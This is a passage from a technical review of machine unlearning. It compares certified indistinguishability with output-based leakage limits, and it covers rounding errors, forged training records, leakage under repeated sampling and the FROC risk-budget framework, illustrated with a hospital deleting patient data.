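The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of rounding in a service that processes one deletion after another. Each update adds a rounding error to the stored statistics, so the equation built from them no longer matches the remaining data. The service may then solve that equation perfectly and still produce a model too far from the retrained one. In a stress test, checking models against the stored equation approved nearly all of those that were too far away.

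The alternative also keeps a strict upper bound on the accumulated rounding error, and certifies a model only if its distance from exact retraining is certain to be within the tolerance. It did not wrongly certify any model. With 32-bit arithmetic, the fast version initially certified 4,838 of the 7,293 acceptable models, while a slower version that recalculates its evidence for every check certified 99.97% of them.

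Zhao and colleagues applied their checks to the outputs of four published unlearning methods, which they left unmodified. For the Newton step of Guo and colleagues, accounting for rounding moved the point at which the developer must retrain by up to four deletion requests. For a method that removes connections from graph data, the outputs did not meet the declared tolerance. Their typical distance from the retrained model was 8.9%, and the check could guarantee a distance of at most 14.1%. Whether a model can meet the tolerance can also depend on its number format. In the main test, no model stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, could meet it, but a model stored in another 16-bit format could.

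That test uses a language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, but only as a fixed source of features. Unlearning changes only a linear classifier with 3,073 inputs on top of it, so the certificate doesn't cover anything Llama learned. The certificate also limits a distance, and Guo and colleagues had shown that such a limit isn't enough to hide a deleted example. Developers can combine this limit with added noise to obtain indistinguishability. Zhao and colleagues state that faithfulness to retraining in this sense doesn't establish that a model has forgotten the meaning of the deleted material.

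### Limits on outputs

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay propose to define unlearning without any reference to a retrained model. In their definition, a grading function compares the model's answer with the true answer, and an answer is admissible if its grade reaches a chosen threshold. Unlearning succeeds if

Pr(admissible answer to a retained input) ≥ 1 − γ, and

Pr(admissible answer to a forget input) ≤ α.

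For the hospital, an answer to a question about a former patient would be admissible if it gave the correct diagnosis, so the second condition limits the leakage rate. The probabilities in this output-based definition are over inputs and answers, whereas those in the definition of indistinguishability are over runs of the unlearning algorithm. The output-based definition concerns the system's true rates, so a team still needs a procedure such as Learn then Test to show with confidence 1 − δ that the system meets it.

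Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay distinguish output control from suppressing outputs. The definition of output control requires only a result, so a filter, further training or a change to the model's architecture can each satisfy it.

The definition works with a single grading function if the grade measures correctness. The paper suggests that the function could also score how toxic or biased an answer is, with higher grades for better answers. But the second condition requires low grades on forget inputs, so the model would have to give toxic answers there. For other harms, a team needs one loss for forget prompts and another for retained prompts.

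Conformal unlearning is a special case for classifiers. *Conformal Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay, 2025) counts an answer as admissible if the model's prediction set contains the true label. After unlearning, the model's sets should contain the true label for at least a share 1 − γ of retained inputs and at most a share α of forget inputs. A developer could trivially meet the second condition by returning an empty set for every forget input, but would first have to recognise all such inputs, including new ones.

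The examples in the forget set must also have something in common, such as a class, a user or a cluster of similar images. If a developer deletes a random tenth of a set of animal photographs, a good classifier will still recognise the deleted cats because it has learned from the remaining ones. Forcing it to fail on them would damage its ability to recognise cats. Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay therefore recommend approximating a retrained model when the forget set is random. In the later paper, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay acknowledge that *Conformal Unlearning* gives no certified procedure for meeting the two conditions.

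### Fake forgetting

Prediction sets can show information that accuracy misses. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2026) looks at images that a model misclassifies after unlearning. These count as forgotten under the usual accuracy measure, but the paper calls it fake forgetting if the true label is still in the model's 95% prediction set.

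The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 images for calibration. They tested three ways of forgetting random parts of the training data: retraining, further training on the retain set, and training on random labels for the forget set. The table shows how many misclassified images still had their true label in the prediction set.

| Method | Forgetting 10% of the data | Forgetting 50% of the data |
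|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 132 of 431 (30.6%) | 1,573 of 2,745 (57.3%) |
| Further training on the retain set | 112 of 192 (58.3%) | 431 of 647 (66.6%) |
| Random labels | 173 of 380 (45.5%) | 1,795 of 2,625 (68.4%) |

Retraining excludes the forgotten images, and because they were chosen at random, the retrained model should treat them like any other new images. When the researchers deleted 10% of the data (5,000 images), the retrained model's sets missed 299 true labels, or 6.0%. When they deleted 50% (25,000 images), the sets missed 1,172, or 4.7%. Both rates are close to the 5% expected for new images, so the true labels that remain in the sets are not evidence that the model retains information about the forgotten images.

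Shi and colleagues argue that accuracy is an unreliable measure of forgetting for any method, and they say explicitly that they are not accusing retraining of fake forgetting. They propose dividing the share of prediction sets that contain the true label by the average set size, so that a true label counts for more when the sets are small. When the purpose of unlearning is privacy, they consider the value closest to the retrained model's to be best. When the purpose is to remove a bias or wrong information, they consider the lowest value on the forget set to be best, and retraining is no longer the standard.

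The gap between accuracy and prediction sets is wider when the items in the forget set have something in common. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay report that, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, retraining cut accuracy on the forget set from 84.06% to 33.07%. The share of forgotten images whose true label was missing from the 95% prediction set rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. They label these figures as percentages, but the figures appear to be fractions, meaning 6% and 8%. Someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the model had forgotten most of the material, but the prediction sets still contained the true label for more than nine in ten of the images.

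How much this reveals depends on the size of the sets. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay found that the sets averaged about 20 labels and still usually contained the true one. A random list of 20 would contain it only a fifth of the time, so the retrained model still held considerable information about the forgotten images, which it must have obtained from the retain set.

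### Does closeness determine behaviour?

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay make three objections to closeness as a standard. One is that models with similar parameters can behave very differently. In the model f(x) = a·b·x, changing b by a small amount t changes the output by a·t·x, which is large if a is large.

They show the same effect in five image classifiers by reversing the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer. This changed each model's parameter vector by less than 2% of its length, but accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 percentage points. In the worst case, reversing about half of the first-layer weights changed 99% of the model's predictions. That was a severe disruption of one important part of the model, but small random noise in all the weights also did serious damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduced the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-50, from 81% to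 32%.

These experiments are good evidence against measuring success by parameter distance. They are not evidence against (ε, ζ)-indistinguishability, which compares the probabilities of models and not the distance between them. The inequality holds for every set of models, including sets that someone defines by behaviour. For any prompt, take S to be all the models that leak on it. Unlearning can then produce a model that leaks on this prompt with a probability of at most e^ε times the probability under retraining, plus ζ. Averaging over prompts gives

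expected leakage rate after unlearning ≤ e^ε × expected leakage rate after retraining + ζ.

Suppose retrained models leak on 2% of prompts on average and ζ is negligible. Unlearned models then leak on at most about 5.4% of prompts on average if ε is 1, and at most 2.2% if ε is 0.1. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay are therefore wrong to claim that certified indistinguishability gives no guarantee about outputs. Dolgova and Stich apply the same inequality to a behavioural event when they compare how often unlearning produces a poor model from two starting points.

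The guarantee is still less useful than a direct limit on the leakage rate, for three reasons. First, it limits an average over the algorithm's randomness, but the hospital deploys the model from a single run. An average of 5.4% could mean that about one run in twenty produces a model that always leaks and the others never leak. Second, the limit becomes meaningless when ε is large. With ε = 10, it exceeds 100% unless retrained models leak on fewer than one prompt in 22,000. Third, the hospital needs to know how often retrained models leak, which it can't measure without retraining. For the method of Koloskova and colleagues, it would also have to apply the noise to the retrained model.

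*Conformal Unlearning* illustrates the practical difficulty. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a model that had undergone certified unlearning was 31.1% accurate on forgotten images and 68.0% on retained ones, compared with 34.8% and 71.3% for a retrained model. Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay accept that ε and ζ limit such differences, but point out that nobody can assess them without a retrained model. They also show that the two models relied on different parts of the same photograph of a peacock. But one pair of models can't refute a statement about probabilities, and two retrained models may also differ from each other.

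### Forged training records

A second objection concerns proof that unlearning took place. A developer might show a former patient a record of the whole training run, listing the examples used in each step and the resulting change in the parameters. Anyone could repeat the steps and confirm that they produce the final model without using the patient's data.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a record may be false. Models learn from small batches of examples, and each step depends only on the batch's average gradient, which can be nearly the same for different batches. A dishonest developer could therefore train on the patient's data, then search for batches without it that would have produced the same steps, and list those in the record. The paper proves that an exact forgery exists if the developer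 can choose the batches freely and draw unlimited new examples from a continuous distribution.

Real datasets are finite, so forged steps usually don't match the true ones exactly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compares the mismatch with the tiny numerical differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a training step. The mismatch from existing forging methods was often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who repeats the steps could detect it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by deriving mathematical limits on how well forgery can work.

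*zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to make forgery harder. These proofs let a developer show that a computation was carried out correctly without disclosing the data. It includes defences against two known forging methods: drawing random batches until one fits, and replacing each forgotten example with the most similar remaining example of the same class. Better forging methods may still appear, and *Towards a Re-evaluation* calls for more research on them.

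Indistinguishability is a property of an unlearning algorithm, so the proof behind a certificate holds for anyone who runs that algorithm, even if records can be forged. A forged record undermines the evidence that a particular developer ran it. The same final parameters may result from training with or without the patient's data, so a verifier has to check the process as well.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay argue that output control avoids the problem because anyone with labelled test examples can check the claim. This is an advantage, but the hospital can't give outsiders a list of former patients and their diagnoses to test for leaks. If the hospital runs the test itself, it could falsify the results or test a different model from the one it deploys. Outsiders then have to trust the test report much as they would a training record.

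### When the retrained model itself leaks

The third objection is that a retrained model may itself leak, as in the Spiderman example of Bogen and colleagues. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay found that CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures, still generated recognisable versions of SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. They present selected pictures, which show that this can happen but not how often.

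They also cite a version of Llama 2 whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. When asked about a fantasy sport played on broomsticks, it answered "Quaffle", a ball used in the books' sport, and attributed the sport to another author's novels. This example doesn't support their point because the model had undergone approximate unlearning, not retraining, so its answer may only show that the unlearning was incomplete. The image generator and the ImageNet test are better evidence.

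For a team that wants to prevent certain outputs, this objection is decisive. If retrained models leak on 2% of prompts and the permitted rate is 1%, even exact unlearning fails. A smaller ε doesn't help, because it only brings the unlearned model closer to a retrained model that leaks too often.

The objection does not apply to a team that wants to remove the influence of particular data, because any remaining knowledge in the retrained model comes from other sources, which nobody asked to remove. An output limit stricter than the retrained model's own leakage rate may force the developer to remove knowledge that came from legitimate sources.

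A strict output limit can itself create a privacy problem. If the hospital's model answers general questions about most people but refuses them for 300 names, anyone who tries a name can find out whether that person was a patient who asked to be forgotten. For this reason, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay warn against giving the same fixed output for all forget inputs, and suggest treating membership in the forget set as a further risk and limiting it too. Requiring the model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one already covers this risk, because retraining would be very unlikely to produce a model that refuses exactly those 300 names.

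### Objections to output control

The most obvious objection to output control is that data protection law mainly regulates what companies do with personal data. A person may have a right to stop a company from using their data even if the model never reveals it. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay reply that unlearning has purposes beyond the GDPR, and that separate research on parameters should address the origin of a model's knowledge. In doing so, they concede the objection for deletion requests. A 1% limit on leaks may help a former patient, but it doesn't show that the hospital has stopped using the patient's records.

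Output control also requires someone to choose the loss in advance, whereas indistinguishability covers every possible test, including ones nobody has thought of. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay reply that this generality is misleading because it leaves unclear which harm the developer is trying to prevent. They argue that an explicit loss states the harm and lets the developer adapt the guarantee to it. An explicit loss is easier to discuss and criticise, but it can also be wrong. If a hospital counts only named diagnoses as leaks, its loss will miss answers that reveal a diagnosis by naming a drug. Indistinguishability with a small ε would limit how much more often the model gives such answers than a retrained model does.

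The model's weights may also keep the data even if its outputs don't reveal it. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay accept this and propose using output control to govern what a deployed system produces, and separate methods to prevent attackers from reconstructing training data from the weights.

Indistinguishability has an advantage over an output limit because it still holds whatever someone later does to the model. If an attacker applies the same further training to an unlearned model and a retrained one, the results satisfy the same inequality with the same ε and ζ. An output limit may fail after further training, which can bring back answers the model had stopped giving. Zhang and colleagues found that small parameter changes could recover a forgotten class from CIFAR-10 classifiers unlearned with several common methods. They also derived a limit on how much such changes can recover after certified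 unlearning. If the hospital gives researchers a copy of the model's parameters, this kind of guarantee is more relevant than a leakage rate measured on the original system.

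## Random answers and repeated attempts

The hospital's team took one answer to each of its 2,000 questions. But a deployed language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a question that got a clean answer in the test may get one that leaks when asked again. A guarantee therefore has to account for how the model chooses its words and how often people will ask.

### Greedy and sampled answers

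A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gets the same answer every time. Sampling picks the next token at random using these probabilities. Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding because it makes results easy to reproduce, but deployed chatbots usually sample.

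Suppose the hospital's model has written "The patient was treated for" and gives "injuries" a probability of 60%, "diabetes" 10%, and many other tokens the remaining 30%. If the patient had diabetes, greedy decoding picks "injuries" and the test finds no leak, but sampling reveals the diagnosis about one time in ten.

Developers control the randomness mainly through two settings, temperature and top-p. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.2, "injuries" goes from 6 times as probable as "diabetes" to 7,776 times, and at T = 0 decoding is greedy. Top-p keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.2, only "injuries" remains in this example, so the answer is the same as with greedy decoding.

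One unlikely token can be enough to start a leak. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 answers from a model that was supposed to have forgotten the price of a driving test, £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave the correct first digit a probability of about 18%. Once it had written the first digits, the probability of the next correct one rose to about 86%. These averages cover only two leaking answers, but they illustrate how a greedy test can miss an answer that the model is still likely to complete once it has started.

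### Bounding the leakage of one prompt

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed testing the whole distribution of answers to a prompt. The tester fixes the prompt, samples n independent answers, scores each one for leakage from 0 to 1, and calculates an upper bound from the scores. Their experiments used n = 1,024, δ = 1% and top-p = 0.9.

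If each answer's score is 0 or 1 and c of n answers leak, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability that the next answer leaks is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(c + 1, n − c) distribution. With no leaks in 1,024 answers and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.45%.

Scholten and colleagues applied this to the version of Llama 2 whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for its question. The greedy answers suggested that unlearning had worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on expected leakage was above 10%. (With a score of 0 or 1, expected leakage is simply the probability of a leak.)

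With 1,024 answers, the upper bound passes 10% only when about 80 of them leak, so the model must have produced the keyword fairly often, though the true probability may still be below 10%. Some of these answers may have been guesses, and nobody had retrained Llama 2 without the books to see how often it would guess the keyword.

Many tests give a graded score instead. For the TOFU benchmark of fictional authors, Scholten and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the true answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. Let F_n(x) be the share of sampled answers that score at most x. Then, with confidence 1 − δ,

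Pr(score > x) ≤ 1 − F_n(x) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution in a sample can differ from the true one. The bound holds for every x at once, so the tester can choose x after seeing the scores. However, the last term adds 4.7 percentage points when n is 1,024, even if no answer scores above x. A tester who fixes x in advance can count each score above x as a leak and use the exact bound, which is 0.45% if there are no leaks.

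The same inequality gives a bound on the average score. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals 1 minus the area under its distribution function, so a lower limit on that function gives an upper limit on the average. For points 0 = τ₀ < τ₁ < … < τ_K = 1, the bound is

1 − Σ (τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ)(F_n(τᵢ) − ε), where ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

and the sum runs from i = 0 to K − 1. With closely spaced points, this is roughly the sample average plus ε, or 5.1 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality would add 4.7, so the bound has no advantage if the tester wants only the average.

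Scholten and colleagues also bound the standard deviation, because two models with the same average can differ in how often they give a very revealing answer. On one TOFU question, pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but very different distributions over 1,024 answers. For quick checks during development, they compute a single score, the average plus twice the standard deviation, which carries no guarantee.

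Each of these bounds applies to a single fixed prompt. If a team calculates a 99% bound for each of 100 questions, up to one of those bounds will be false on average. The bounds also don't cover questions the team didn't test, a limitation Scholten and colleagues acknowledge.

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this approach measures leakage in single answers and does not account for people who ask again. However, the tester can convert the bound to cover repeated attempts. If each answer leaks with probability at most b, the chance of at least one leak in k independent answers is at most 1 − (1 − b)^k. For the clean sample of 1,024 answers, this upper bound is 36% over 100 attempts. To lower it to 1%, the tester would need about 46,000 clean answers to that question.

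### The same average with different consequences

Suppose the hospital's model leaks in 1% of answers on average, and people make 100 independent attempts at each prompt. If 1% of prompts leak every time and the others never do, 1% of prompts leak at least once. If every prompt leaks 1% of the time, the share that leak at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A test that samples one answer to each of 2,000 random prompts cannot distinguish these models, because the number of leaks has the same binomial distribution for both. The test gives a valid limit on the average leakage rate of either model, but it doesn't show how quickly the risk of a leak grows with repeated attempts.

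Testing only greedy answers may give about the right average leakage rate while wrongly clearing many individual questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared greedy and sampled answers to 400 TOFU questions from a model unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO). The average leakage rate was 19.0% with greedy decoding and 20.5% with sampling. For the 81% of questions with clean greedy answers, 10.7% of sampled answers leaked. For the questions with leaking greedy answers, only 62.4% of sampled answers leaked, so the two differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

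### Leakage across k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues' measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k independent answers to a prompt:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

where S₁ to S_k are the scores. If the score is 0 or 1 and a prompt leaks with probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average over prompts is then the share of prompts that one would expect to leak at least once in k attempts.

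To estimate it, the tester samples n answers to each prompt, with n at least as large as k. If c of them leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain a leak. For graded scores, the tester averages the highest score in each group. The estimate is unbiased, and it varies less than the result from a single batch of k answers.

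An unbiased estimate can fall below the true value, so it is not an upper bound. Reisizadeh and colleagues used 200 answers per prompt. If a prompt leaks 0.1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that all 200 answers are clean, and the estimated probability of a leak in k attempts is then zero for every k. The true probability for 128 attempts is 12%. Averaging over many prompts reduces such errors, but the paper gives no confidence bound for new prompts.

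The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, LLaMA2-7B on the news part of MUSE, and Zephyr-7B-beta on the biology questions of WMDP. The table shows results for TOFU with temperature and top-p both at 1, and its last column is the share of correct answers on retained questions. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that sets priorities between forgetting and retaining.

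| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| NPO with entropy term | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| Partial model collapse | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
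| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

With partial model collapse, which repeatedly trains a model on its own preferred answers, leakage rose from 1.0% on a single attempt, the same rate as in the example, to 14.9% over 128 attempts. It would have reached 72% if every question leaked at the same rate, and stayed at 1% if all the leaks came from the same 1% of questions. Real leakage rates evidently vary a lot between questions, so a team can't calculate leak@128 from the average single-answer rate.

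The retrained model's result is the most surprising in the table. The model was trained on 180 of the fictional authors but not the 20 in the forget set, yet the judge found a correct answer to 62.2% of the questions about those 20 within 128 attempts. These must be lucky guesses or errors by the judge. Many TOFU questions ask for things like an author's genre, which has a limited number of possible answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues also show a retrained model correctly answering, in the worst of 64 samples, that bus route 669 will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland.

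Their conclusion that unlearned models still hold the forgotten information therefore needs to be checked against the retrained model's figure. NPO's 74.5% exceeds that figure by about 12 percentage points, which may indicate remaining influence. BLUR-NPO's 55.2% is below it, so it is not evidence of such influence. For someone who only wants to prevent the output, the whole 55.2% counts as failure, because a correct guess may still be harmful.

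On the news questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues used word overlap instead of a yes-or-no judgement. For NPO, the highest overlap among the answers to each question rose from an average of 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128, close to the original model's 0.97. On WMDP, leakage also rose with the number of answers for Li and colleagues' method, which disturbs internal activations. It stayed flat for NPO, but only because that model produced gibberish when asked to answer freely.

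Later papers have mostly used repeated sampling to test new methods rather than to repeat this comparison. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses random sampling as one way to recover forgotten knowledge. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) adds a detector that replaces suspicious answers with "I don't know". On the cybersecurity questions of WMDP, one small model answered 0.25% of questions correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and another answered none. Random guessing among four options would produce a correct answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time, so the detector must have blocked nearly all the questions. This is good evidence that the detector works on these questions, but it doesn't show what the models still know.

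Even unlimited sampling tests only the model's outputs. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model's final layer can hide information that earlier layers still carry. In one example, a model unlearned with NPO gave the wrong year for a party, but a small decoder trained on an earlier layer produced the right one.

### Training against sampled leaks

Scholten and colleagues tried to reduce leaks by making the answers to forget prompts less random. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Their training loss adds two entropy terms to an existing unlearning loss:

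unlearning loss + λ_f × (entropy on the forget set) + λ_r × (entropy on the retain set).

The weight λ_f is positive, so training lowers the entropy on forget prompts, while a slightly negative λ_r protects variety on other prompts. While generating an answer, the system sets the temperature to 0 if the model's average confidence in its most likely tokens exceeds 0.9.

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this reduces variety, arguing that good unlearning should remove only the sensitive answers and keep the rest varied. The method does reduce variety on forget prompts. On unrelated questions, however, Scholten and colleagues found that a sufficiently negative λ_r made answers more varied than those of the NPO model without entropy terms. The model's general performance scores also changed little, ranging from 0.469 to 0.512, compared with about 0.50 before.

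A more serious weakness is that low entropy only makes an answer consistent. If the most likely answer leaks, the model will now leak almost every time instead of only some of the time. The method relies on the unlearning loss to make the most likely answer safe.

In the table, adding the entropy term to NPO slightly increased leakage. This is weak evidence against the full method, because the formula Reisizadeh and colleagues give for this version has no entropy term for the retain set and no switch to temperature 0. They also used a different model and a learning rate ten times smaller.

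RULE, a method from the same paper, samples answers from the model during training, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and trains again. It reduced leak@128 to 4.1% without harming performance on retained questions. On TOFU, however, RULE trained on the same forget questions used in the test, so the figure can't support a guarantee for new questions. The figure is also so far below the retrained model's 62.2% that an observer could easily tell the two models apart.

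### Choosing the sampling unit

A guarantee of "at most 1%" is unclear unless it specifies what the percentage is of. The table lists four options for the hospital.

| Unit | What a 1% limit means | What the team samples independently |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1% of answers leak | prompts, with one answer each |
| Prompt | 1% of prompts leak at least once in k attempts | prompts, with k answers each |
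| Session | 1% of conversations contain a leak | whole conversations |
| User | 1% of users receive a leak within a stated period | users, with all their answers in that period |

A unit's loss is 1 if it contains any leak and 0 otherwise. The exact bound requires 299 clean units for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. If each unit is a prompt with 100 attempts, that means 29,900 answers. The units must be independent, but answers within a unit may depend on each other, as they do in a conversation where earlier replies are part of the model's input.

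The team could also derive a user-level limit from a limit on single answers. If each user receives 100 answers, the share of users who see a leak is at most 100 times the leakage rate per answer. A 1% limit per answer is useless here because it allows every user to see one leak. To keep the share of users to 1%, the team would need a limit of 0.01% per answer, and establishing that limit takes 29,956 clean answers to independently drawn prompts.

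Sampling users directly takes almost the same total number of answers, but it can succeed when the conversion fails. For example, a system that always leaks to 0.5% of users and never to anyone else meets the 1% limit for users, but its leak rate per answer is 50 times too high for the conversion.

A limit per answer makes sense if the harm grows with the number of leaks and people rarely repeat a question. If one leak is enough to expose a patient and staff can regenerate an answer, the hospital needs a limit per prompt that covers a stated number of attempts. If staff often ask about the same patient in different ways, it needs a limit per session or per user.

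The guarantee must also state the decoding settings, because the leakage rate depends on temperature and top-p. On TOFU, top-p had the larger effect. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage stayed nearly constant as k grew when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but rose when top-p was 1, even at temperature 0.2. This is probably because a low temperature still allows tokens that are almost as probable as the most likely one, whereas a top-p of 0.2 usually removes them. Scholten and colleagues' bounds are for a top-p of 0.9, so they don't cover a system that can also draw from the least likely tokens.

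If the hospital always runs its model at temperature 0, it should test greedy answers, and repeating an identical prompt produces no new answer. A rephrased question is still a new attempt, so k must be the number of different wordings tried. If users can change the settings, the hospital has to either limit users to settings it has tested or certify each permitted combination with a correction for multiple tests.

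## Choosing unlearning settings under a risk budget

Developers have little theory to guide their choice of an unlearning method and its parameters. In *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025), for example, one parameter controls the trade-off between forgetting and general performance, but no theory gives its best value, so developers have to find it by trying many values.

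A team that has tried many settings also needs a rule for choosing one. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, subtracts the mean score on forget data from the mean score on retained data and picks the setting with the largest difference. Under this rule, a setting that scores 90 on retained data and 40 on forget data ties with one that scores 60 and 10. The rule also selects a setting even when all of them leak too much.

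A team with a risk budget first states how much leakage and damage it will tolerate, then looks for settings that stay within those limits. *FROC* (Goh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a framework for language models.

### How FROC scores a setting

FROC gives each setting a forgetting score s and a utility penalty u. Both use the model's text loss, which is high when the model finds the true text improbable. The forgetting score is

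s = ln(text loss on the forget set) + (highest forget accuracy of any setting − this setting's forget accuracy),

and the utility penalty is

u = ln(text loss on the retain set / lowest such loss of any setting) + (highest retain accuracy of any setting − this setting's retain accuracy).

A higher s means stronger forgetting, and a higher u means more damage to performance on retained data. FROC combines the two into a "unified risk":

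R = w₁ · softplus(B − s) + w₂ · softplus(u), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z).

B is the forgetting score that counts as sufficient. Softplus is a smooth version of the rule "zero if z is negative, otherwise z". It equals 0.05 at z = −3, 0.69 at z = 0 and 3.05 at z = 3, so the first term is small when s is well above B and grows when s falls short. A developer can use the weights to prioritize forgetting or performance. Goh and colleagues set both to 1.

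Suppose B is 1. On the forget set, a setting has a text loss of 3 and accuracy 20 percentage points below the highest in the grid. On the retain set, its text loss is 10% above the lowest and its accuracy is 5 percentage points below the highest. Then s is about 1.30, u is about 0.15, and the unified risk is 0.55 + 0.77 = 1.32.

FROC next averages the risk over a set of reference examples and computes a "conformal unlearning risk", which is the smaller of two upper bounds. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value has an exponential term and a binomial term, and each bound is the value at which one of these terms equals δ. Goh and colleagues use the same symbol for the conformal unlearning risk and the forgetting threshold, so B stands for both here.

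FROC repeats the calculation for every setting in a grid and stores the results in a lookup table. A developer can enter a risk limit to get the settings whose stored risk is below it, or look up the stored risk of a particular setting. Goh and colleagues say they use the Bonferroni correction to account for the number of settings.

### What the tests found

Goh and colleagues tested three variants of gradient ascent on LLaMA3.1-8B, RedPajama-7B and Amber Chat. The first was plain gradient ascent, the second added ordinary training steps (descent), and the third added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. They evaluated the variants on 12,000 samples, half from the forget set and half from the retain set.

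No variant was best for every model. Gradient ascent with descent had a risk near zero on LLaMA3.1-8B and Amber Chat, but on RedPajama-7B only the variant with the KL penalty had a low risk. All the combinations used the same configuration, so a different learning rate might have changed the ranking. Even so, the result is a good reason for developers to test settings on the model they will deploy instead of copying them from another model.

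The unified risk did less well. As it rose, accuracy fell on both forgotten and retained samples, and it fell faster on the forgotten ones. A developer who minimised the risk would therefore have chosen the setting that forgot the least. Goh and colleagues conclude that the unified risk captures the trade-off between forgetting and performance, but in these tests it seems to have measured mainly how aggressively a setting changed the model.

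The values near zero also don't fit the formula. The penalty u compares each setting with the best in the grid, so it can't be negative, and softplus(u) is at least ln 2, about 0.69. With both weights at 1, no setting can have a unified risk below that, so the reported values must come from a different scale or formula.

*FROC* also gives conflicting accounts of how the reference set's size affects risk. Goh and colleagues write that a larger reference set helps reduce the conformal unlearning risk, but then describe a curve on which the unified risk rises with the size of the set, which they explain by saying that more examples make the assessment stricter. The average of a random sample does not tend to rise as the sample grows, and a valid upper bound tends to fall towards the average. For an average loss of 0.3 and δ = 10%, the bound falls from about 0.39 with 100 examples to 0.31 with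 10,000.

### A budget stated as a bound

FROC's central condition is

Pr(loss ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ.

Goh and colleagues say they treat this as a risk budget, not a formal guarantee, and they name provable guarantees as a long-term goal. But they also write that the condition holds "with probability at least 1 − δ" and call B a high-probability upper bound, so a hospital that read only the condition would reasonably take it for a guarantee.

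The formula limits the average loss, so it doesn't support the condition, which is about individual losses. Suppose 330 of 1,100 answers leak, giving an average 0/1 loss of 0.3. At δ = 10%, the formula gives a bound of about 0.33, so we can be 90% confident that the leakage rate is at most about 33%. FROC's condition would instead mean that at least 90% of answers have a loss of 0.33 or less. Every loss is either 0 or 1, so only answers that don't leak qualify, and they make up about 70%.

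A developer who wants a limit on individual losses can get one from split conformal prediction. But if 30% of answers leak and δ is 10%, that limit will almost always be 1, which is valid but useless because no loss can exceed 1.

### The theorem behind the formula

The formula appears to come from *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), which *FROC* does not cite. *C-RAG* is about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant examples and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Its settings are the number of examples retrieved, the number of answers generated and the similarity allowed between those answers. The loss is 1 minus the ROUGE-L overlap between the reference text and the best answer, so it lies between 0 and 1.

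The theorem requires a team to fix a setting and a loss function with values between 0 and 1 before looking at the calibration data. The team then draws n calibration examples independently from the population in which it will use the system, and computes an upper bound B from their average loss. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration examples, the expected loss on a new example from that population is at most B.

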